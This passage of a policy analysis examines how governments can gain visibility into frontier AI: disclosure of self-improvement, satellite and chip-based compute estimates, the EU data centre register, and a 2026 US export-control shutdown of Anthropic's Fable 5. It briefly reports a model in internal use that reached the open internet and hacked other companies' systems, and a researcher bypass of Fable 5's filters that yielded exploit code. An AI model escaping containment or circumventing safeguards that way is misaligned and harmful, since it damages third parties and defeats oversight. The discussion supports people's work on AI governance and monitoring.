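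A weakness of voluntary publication is that each company decides what to publish and when to stop. Naam made little use of Anthropic's figures because the company had released less detailed data than OpenAI. A government comparing developers would have the same problem. OpenAI itself says the law should require developers to track and publicly report signs of recursive self-improvement.

Oddly, IFP would compel less disclosure on this point than OpenAI would. It wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and require disclosure about risk management, incidents and intended model behaviour, but it recommends no legal mandate for the three categories on technology and pace. A government would learn from those three categories when a dangerous capability is near. Under IFP's plan, it would depend on companies to volunteer that information, or on government experts working inside the companies,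 which IFP also recommends.

### Models in use before release

Governments could test only publicly available models if those kept pace with developers' internal ones. IFP reports that in August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in capabilities. But METR's study, conducted with inside access, found a marked acceleration by October.

Part of the difference comes from unreleased models. According to Infobae, Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times the earlier rate, and METR arrived at 1.9 because it also counted models that the company had not yet released. This changed the estimate only modestly, since METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 1.7. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes some commentators who say that the acceleration is visible only when internal models are included, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.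 The contrast with Epoch AI's tests is sharper, but those covered more companies and ended earlier.

Models can also do harm before release. IFP notes that the state laws in California and New York would not have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which a model in internal use reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

One could object that the delay is short. If unreleased models are only about two months ahead, as the America First Policy Institute estimated for early 2026, a government that waits for the release doesn't lose much. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.5 in two months, which is less than it grows between two quarterly reports. The objection therefore seems right for most purposes, but it fails if a company holds a model back for much longer, or if the danger comes from the company's internal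 use of the model.

That second possibility also bears on the more general objection that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. For most harms this is sensible. Officials can forbid employers to use a biased hiring program without visiting the company that trained the model, and the rule will still make sense when the technology changes. But when a developer uses a model to build the next one, that use is itself part of AI development. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. Even a government that regulated only uses would have to look inside the company to regulate this kind of use.

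### Acting before it is too late

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse. Four are reversible, such as the political influence of AI companies, and six would be difficult to reverse. The other five would be almost impossible to reverse, and include training a catastrophically dangerous model and releasing one.

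Training is on the list because nobody knows how to prove that a model has been deleted. Developers save many copies during training, spread across many chips, and the weights of the top open models take only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A company could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to convince a rival country that none remained. On this view, OpenAI's mandatory evaluation would come at the wrong stage, because a government that first sees a model in a pre-release test may already be too late.

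These are Barnett's own judgments, and they concern models more dangerous than any the paper claims exist today. For most current models, release is easier to undo. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or add safeguards, as long as nobody has stolen the weights. Harm done before then may be permanent, but harm from fraud or bad advice would usually be limited. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for models whose weights are public or stolen, and for capabilities that could quickly kill many people.

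The argument also supports giving governments more than the ability to monitor. If intervention after release is too late, a government needs the power to intervene before release. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about OpenAI's plan, which would not let CAISI stop a release. Disclosure would not prevent the release, and a lawsuit afterwards would not undo a biological attack. Someone who accepts all four premises should find such a plan incomplete.

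### Developers' interest in asking for visibility

A developer might ask to be monitored because it prefers that to being stopped. OpenAI has published several internal measurements somewhat to its own disadvantage, so its concern is probably genuine. But its blueprint would also serve its interests by leaving the release decision with the developer and having federal law override state laws on the same risks.

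The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the timing is the main danger. Congress could cancel the state laws in a single vote, including California's, which is already in force and carries penalties. The federal system would depend on tests and qualified assessors that do not exist yet and would take years to create, so companies could face neither state nor federal rules in the meantime. Settling the definitions could also take years. A 2022 US law requires companies to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later officials had still not settled what counts as one.

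The institute also asks who would design the measurements. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the tests for recursive self-improvement with the frontier developers, using the developers' data. Some cooperation is unavoidable, because the companies have most of the expertise. But the companies would then be helping to define dangerous progress, and that definition would determine which models got attention. The institute recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say.

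None of this refutes the argument for monitoring. OpenAI also proposes enforceable penalties and opposes blanket protection from liability, although the institute finds the liability proposal too vague to apply. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a different system, modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Legislators who support the reporting duties OpenAI proposes could adopt them and keep the state laws until the federal system worked.

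### Who would read the reports

Monitoring requires people who can understand the information they receive, and governments have few of them. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. At that level of funding, the Institute for Security and Technology expects the main constraints to be expert staff, whom companies can pay more, and secure facilities for classified work. Computing power matters less, since testing a finished model takes little of it compared with training one. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the US government had cut about a third of the workforce at its main civilian cybersecurity agency, some 1,000 people, before planning to hire back about 300.

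These numbers are small by government standards, and the institute counts only about five frontier developers in the US. It suggests officials could assess the models themselves instead of waiting for a private auditing industry to appear. Hiring would be a problem, because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them and may want to go back. The institute recommends conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods.

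The staffing objection is mainly an argument about budgets. It becomes more serious if a legislature creates reporting duties but never pays for staff to read the reports. Whittlestone and Clark warned of a similar failure, in which a measurement body has no connection to the officials who make decisions.

### Leaks and concentrated power

Detailed reports could leak to competitors or foreign intelligence services. IFP replies that most or all of the leading companies in the US and China probably know the general science already, so publishing it would change little. It makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack. This is reasonable for broad trends, but Anthropic evidently made its redactions because it believed that its evidence would help others. Confidential reports to a regulator would lower the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that companies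 publish a redacted version and file the full one with the government, which could then check what the public version left out.

Secrecy also raises the worry that a few officials would know about powerful systems that nobody else did, and might favour one company over another or want a system for their own purposes. IFP generally prefers public disclosure, and warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse. It also warns that a leading company that automates its research faster could move far ahead of public models and gain a significant advantage in hacking or persuasion. Confidentiality increases this concentration of knowledge, but publication makes leaks worse, so a government cannot remove both dangers. The usual compromise is to publish summaries and keep the details confidential, which works only if someone outside the agency, such as a legislative committee,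 can also see the details.

### What developers do not know themselves

An honest and complete report can still be wrong. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR found that the company had relied on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how its questions were framed, among other problems. In later informal polls, Anthropic employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae. METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A government that received such figures unchecked could easily be more misled than one that received nothing.

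METR could criticize the survey because it had seen how Anthropic reached its conclusion. This is a reason for reports to include the underlying evidence and for reviewers to be free to disagree. But even with weeks of access later in the year, METR's researchers remained quite unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. Anthropic's own researchers were unsure too, so more access would not have resolved the uncertainty.

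By comparing several developers, a government could learn things that no single developer knows. It might notice that three companies had reached the same capability within a month, or that one company's safeguards failed where another's worked. This requires comparable measurements, which are often unavailable at present. For example, text-prediction scores such as OpenAI's depend on how a developer divides text into units and what data it trains on, so two companies' scores can't be compared directly. To compare companies reliably, a government would have to run its own tests on every company's models, including unreleased ones.

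## What can be observed without a developer's cooperation

A government can learn a good deal about AI hardware without a developer's help. Satellites photograph large data centres, chipmakers report their sales to investors, and builders and electricity suppliers file records with local authorities. Outside researchers have combined these sources into public estimates of where the world's AI chips are and who owns them. The estimates cover inputs fairly well, but they reveal little about projects and almost nothing about capabilities.

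### From cooling units to chips

Analysts use satellite images that look like ordinary photographs taken from above. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and the European Space Agency provides lower-resolution images for free. Even a small country could afford these images, and it wouldn't need permission from the country it was observing.

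Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group gets from an image to an estimate of computing capacity:

1. Analysts find the site, usually from news or company announcements. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, they searched one county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana.
2. They check that it is a data centre. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory.
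3. They count the cooling units and measure the fans. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the size of the cooling plant indicates how much power the equipment inside can draw.
4. They convert cooling capacity into power, with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
5. They convert power into a number of chips.

The last two steps use simple formulas, in which IT power means the power available to the computing equipment:

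IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

One building at Google's site in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what the water flow in a permit document implies.

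The final step requires the power and speed of each chip, but satellite images don't show which type of chip is inside a building. Unless the company has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from what the building's owner was buying about three months earlier. This inference can be wrong because the mix of chips changes quickly. By January 2026, Nvidia's new B300 chip brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the older H100 brought in less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

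Analysts express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The type of chip makes a large difference to how much capacity a data centre gets from its power. On Epoch AI's list, the data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power, at 1,037 MW, but a capacity of only 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has 946 MW and a capacity of 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

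### How accurate the estimates are

A site's true cooling capacity could in theory be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, but the errors look smaller in practice. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison slightly understates the errors, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference figures. The group's wider analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

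Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model returned a power use of 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the error because no building of that size could use so much power, but a smaller error could have gone unnoticed. Using several sources helps. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of the power per building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts.

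Coverage is a bigger limitation than accuracy. When Epoch AI published *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), its database had 13 sites, all in the US, with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 2026 it had 96 sites, still mostly American, with an estimated 46% of world capacity, though the true figure could be from 30% to 79%.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from a satellite image. The Federation replies that images cannot show the chips but can independently confirm construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's later results mostly support the Federation on power, because an analyst whose estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 can still tell a 100 MW site from a 1,000 MW one.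 Heim and Pilz still seem right about the number and type of chips. Outsiders get the type from sales data or company statements, and they calculate the number by assuming that the owner has filled the building.

### Announcements compared with images

The Federation of American Scientists' study compared images of two sites with what companies and officials had said about them. One was a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, built by the company Khazna. In October 2024 Khazna announced that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed disturbed earth and the outline of the site. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. What looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

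As the study acknowledges, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the opening date is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Khazna first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for the initial phase. Anyone with the images could have seen that the original date was unrealistic. A government that wants to know when a rival's computing capacity will be ready should therefore trust the images more than the press releases.

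The other site was Colossus, the data centre in Memphis that xAI built to train its Grok models. Epoch AI estimated from the cooling equipment that it used between 200 and 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW. The study also estimated the capacity of a new substation at 150 MW because it was about the same size as a neighbouring one, and this matched the local utility's figure. The utility had already published its plans, so the substation estimate illustrates the method without really testing it.

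Colossus is also the best example of outside observation changing a company's behavior. According to the study, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. Officials approved 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Observation worked because the permit limited the number of turbines, which anyone could count from the air. Few AI rules limit something so visible. If a law requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, aerial images will not show whether it did.

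### Following the chips from factory to owner

In chip accounting, analysts estimate how many AI chips manufacturers have made and sold, then work out who bought them. This is feasible because few companies are involved. Only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chipmakers' earnings reports give a rough total, and analysts and the press report the major purchases.

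Tracing chips to their owners accounts for more of them than satellites do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to examine how much computing capacity could exist without outsiders knowing. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips (probably counted in H100-equivalents), or 78%, to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners, which the data groups together, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

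Most of that last group is probably unremarkable. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, projects backed by governments outside the US, businesses that buy their own hardware, and national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of it, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, though a loose one, since a cluster of a million H100-equivalents would be nearly as large as Colossus 2. Chip accounting alone can't rule out a hidden site of that size, but adding satellite images can make an observer much more confident that none exists.

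The accounts also don't show when chips come into use. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may take weeks or months more to reach a working data centre. The accounts don't show where the chips are either, since an American company may install them in Malaysia.

For governing AI, a greater drawback is that the owner is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, with 90% ranges:

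| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The narrowest range is for SpaceXAI, which owned most of the chips it used. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide capacity between AI research, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers. The estimate for OpenAI depends partly on the company's own figures for its power capacity, so it isn't fully independent of the developer's cooperation.

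### Power and permit records

Data centres keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and in the US these usually require an air quality permit. Permit applications give the number and capacity of the generators, and often the number of buildings planned. Local authorities put many of them online. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of large new customers provide further information.

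Permits are the best evidence of what a company intends to build, since images taken before construction starts show only bare ground. But companies sometimes change their plans, as Microsoft did when it paused construction of the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. Backup capacity has also become a worse guide to a site's total power, because the largest AI sites are increasingly built with too little of it to run at full load.

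How much a foreign government can learn from public records depends on the host country's laws. An official in Brussels or Jakarta can read a permit filed in Memphis, but many countries publish nothing comparable. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite images are particularly useful for less transparent countries, and names China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as examples.

Electricity suppliers can also help identify data centres, which draw a large, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A government could ask suppliers in its territory for a list of customers with this pattern without contacting any AI company. The list would contain many false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the US, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW, as well as smelters, paper mills and large hospitals. Comparing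 the list with satellite images would eliminate many of these, because sites that stand out in one source may look ordinary in the other.

### How small a facility outsiders can find

All these methods work less well on smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed each method at different sizes, assuming that nobody was trying to hide the site:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Satellite and aerial images | Electricity records |
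|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 10 MW or more | Mostly detectable, because the cooling plant is unusually large for the building | The supplier can see the load but cannot tell it from other heavy users |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to distinguish, with cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | One of a large number of medium-sized customers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive feature | Lost among millions of ordinary customers |

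Human sources and documents also become scarcer as sites shrink, since a small facility employs fewer people and attracts less attention.

The 10 MW limit comes from a single open analysis, in which a computer program classified satellite images. The program recognized every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public research suggests. The Federation of American Scientists, however, doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres without knowing roughly where to look. Recognizing a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one, which may explain the disagreement.

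A facility has to be larger to be detected if someone is deliberately hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. Concealment matters more for a treaty between rivals than for domestic regulation, since most companies advertise their data centres to customers.

### The European register of data centres

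The European Union requires operators of data centres on its territory to report, so it doesn't have to rely on satellites to find them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* covers every data centre whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. That is enough for roughly 500 H100s, a twentieth of the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. On paper, the European Commission can see sites that an analyst using satellite images would probably miss.

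Each year the operator reports the site's owner, location, floor area, installed power, energy and water use, data traffic, and details such as the refrigerants it uses. An official who knew the installed power could skip the most error-prone part of Epoch AI's method and go straight to estimating the number of chips. The official could also use the energy figures to work out how busy the site was. If equipment rated at 10 megawatts used 70 gigawatt-hours in a year, it ran at about 80% of capacity on average.

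But the scheme exists to measure sustainability, and it omits most of what an AI regulator would want to know. Operators do not have to say whether they have AI chips, who uses them or what for. They report server capacity, but the measure is designed for conventional processors. Where customers install their own servers in a shared building, the operator may collect their figures anonymously. Reports cover the previous calendar year and are due in May, so a site that opened in January 2026 would first appear in May 2027.

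The European Commission can see every data centre report, and each member state can see those from its own territory. The public gets only national and EU-wide totals and averages. Under a rule the Commission published in September 2026, public labels will grade each site's energy and water efficiency from August 2027. According to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), the new system will still not publish a site's total electricity use, and sites that serve only defence and civil protection are exempt.

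Many operators have not reported at all. The Green Web Foundation put participation in the first round at about 36% and knew of no consequences for those who failed to report. Other reports were incomplete. In the Netherlands, sites with 48% of the reported floor space gave no figures for energy use, according to the Uptime Institute (2025). Unwillingness explains only part of this. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data. But a reporting duty without any penalty gives them little reason to install the meters needed to collect it.

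The scheme could become more useful for AI. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, notes that a review due by the end of 2028 may consider indicators of equipment performance and some auditing of the reported data. If the Commission added the number and type of AI chips to the data it collects, it would have a better map of the chips in the EU than any outside researcher could make, though it would still not know what they were being used for.

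### From a building to a training run

The table assumes that an authority has found a data centre and knows exactly how many chips it contains. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that, the same rate as in the earlier example of 10,000 chips. The table shows how long a run would take at that rate to reach 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's training run. The power figures include cooling and other overheads.

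| H100s | Power | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 days | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 29 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 290 days | 40 years |

These times are approximate. They roughly halve if the developer trains with 8-bit arithmetic, which makes an H100 about twice as fast. Epoch AI believes most frontier developers now train this way.

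In a year, the owner of the 100,000-chip site could train about 125 models that each reached the European threshold. It could instead train one model the size of Grok 4 and spend the remaining seven months on experiments, or train nothing and use all the chips to answer customers' questions. The building and its cooling towers would look the same in each case, and the annual electricity use might be similar. Even a perfect count of the chips would give only an upper limit on what the owner could have trained.

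Outsiders often don't know which company is using a data center's chips, let alone for which model. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents, but lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". The rental arrangements for cloud companies' sites are often secret.

The table also shows that physical evidence is better for tracking who could be training at the frontier than for deciding whether a particular model falls under the law. A model can cross the European threshold after ten months on 1,000 chips, in a building that an outside observer would probably not recognize as an AI data centre. An authority that relied on satellites to enforce the threshold would miss such a model. But nobody could train a model the size of Grok 4 on so few chips in a useful time.

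### Research that leaves little physical trace

Some of the work that advances AI needs very little hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could check for prohibited research and finds that chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or about 10^21 FLOP in total, which eight H100s could perform in less than four days. Scher calls a cluster of this size "effectively undetectable".

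The other half took more. Scher points out that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a developer has to test the promising ones at a larger scale, which makes the work easier to detect. But an outsider would see only a busy data centre and could not tell an important experiment from a routine one. Most of the methods Scher lists for finding out depend on people or records, such as whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and reviews of training code. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI, so there are many possible sources, but few work outside the companies.

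Physical evidence also becomes less informative as algorithms improve. At the rates Barnett cites, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take 1,000 in about four years at the slowest rate and a little over one year at the fastest. The facility it requires is hard to hide today, but would by then be small enough to be hard to find.

A model's capabilities leave almost no physical trace, since two models trained in the same building with the same amount of compute can differ in what they can do. Until a model goes on sale, an authority can assess its capabilities only with access from the developer or information from someone who has used it.

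## How national governments obtain information from developers

A government can order developers to report information, ask them to share it, or demand it under an investigative power that predates AI. The US federal government has done all three since 2023, and in June 2026 it also forced two models off the market. California and New York have passed reporting laws. Britain relies on agreements with developers, while China requires companies to file with the authorities when they offer AI services to the public.

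### The federal reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) created the first US duty to report on frontier AI. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and capacity. The reports on training plans were probably more useful than those on clusters, because satellites can find sites of that size.

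The duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which Frazier and Rozenshtein would also use for quarterly surveys. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer such a survey risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, but its managers might take the prison term seriously.

The Commerce Department began collecting information in early 2024 and proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that September, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The reports led to no publicly known restriction on any model. This is weak evidence against reporting duties, because no known model had reached 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order, and the order gave the department no power to stop a project that worried it.

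### Access before release

In the United States, voluntary testing of AI models continued after the change of president. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release since 2024, and that many other leading developers have since done the same. The institute thinks the government can rely on such arrangements and does not need coercive powers.

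In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The company gave it only to selected organizations that would use it for defence. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objected that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing it more widely.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if it did, give the government access for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count, using classified tests of how well they can hack.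 The part of the Commerce Department that includes CAISI is only consulted.

The 30 days in Trump's order come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before public release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) is not quite right to describe them as a period before public release, or to find the approach very similar to Biden's. Biden's order required companies to hand over the results of their own tests, starting when they were still planning the training. Trump's order lets the government run the tests itself, but only if the developer volunteers, and only on models that are good at hacking. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The order also disclaims any authority to create a mandatory licensing system.

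### The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic

Ten days later, Commerce showed that a government could stop Anthropic from offering a model. On June 9, the company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small group of organizations that defend software against attack. At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the US. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company had no way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut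 both models down for everyone.

The US government had already learned something about Fable 5 by testing it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack the model's filters before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the filters for a wide range of dangerous tasks.

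This changed when researchers at Amazon reported a narrower way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government did not learn of this through a reporting duty. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that a US company had approached senior officials. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

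In July, a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, about the Journal's report, and he would not confirm it. He said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that it relied on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). When she asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's function. Outsiders cannot check this account because Commerce never publicly described a specific threat. Anthropic wrote on the day of the shutdown that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered it only verbal evidence.

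Anthropic then tested whether the bypass mattered. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the comparison should be easy to repeat because other people can use most of those models.

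If Anthropic is right, the government knew about the bypass but had not established that it gave attackers anything new. Officials could have checked by running the same tests on models already on sale, without any further access to Anthropic. An agreed way of judging jailbreaks, which did not exist, might have helped them more than further access. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on added capability.

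The decision has a reasonable defence. Officials who feared that Fable 5 might give criminals the abilities of Mythos 5 could not know how soon someone would find a wider bypass, and they could reverse a shutdown but not a successful attack on a power grid. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". But that left little time to settle a technical dispute about a product that, according to Anthropic, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

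The administration's existing hostility to Anthropic may also explain its response. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the US usually applies to foreign adversaries, and the two were in court over it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) mentions speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. This makes it harder to tell how much of the response was due to the new information rather than the existing dispute.

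### The legal power Commerce used

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly, for example to American companies that sell chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. It can issue them quickly because it does not publish them and, according to Kessler, does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

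The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Anthropic would have faced criminal and civil penalties if it had ignored the letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

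Mayer Brown, a law firm, identifies several ways in which this use of the powers was new:

- Commerce had previously written controls for models' weights, but never for a model itself.
- It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give it authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it had none.
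- The rules on military intelligence apply to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Members of Congress also wrote to Lutnick on June 18, calling the letter a significant new application of export controls that raised important questions for the rest of the industry (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

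Export controls were also a poor fit for the danger. They restrict foreigners' access, so they would not have stopped an American criminal from using Fable 5 to attack a hospital. American users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Officials used export controls because no federal law gave them a clear way to suspend a dangerous model for everyone.

### Access gained through the restrictions

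On June 26 Commerce allowed certain approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. It had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new filters and agreed that they were extremely strong.

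Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. In its own list of commitments, Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the filters that protect those models. It said it would assign technical staff to work with government testers, quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and provide computing capacity for government testing.

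OpenAI also changed its plans at the government's request, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad release on July 8. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order.

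In this case the government intervened first and gained some of its visibility into development afterwards. Commerce acted on another company's report and whatever tests the government had done. The prospect of further letters then gave both leading developers a strong reason to cooperate. The government would probably have gained some of this access anyway, because Anthropic had been working with officials on the June order for weeks before the shutdown. But developers may volunteer more to a government that has shown it is willing to act.

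Commerce also intervened after release, which some advocates of monitoring fear is too late. But Anthropic and its cloud partners could still switch off both models, and did so within hours of the letter.

### A classified framework

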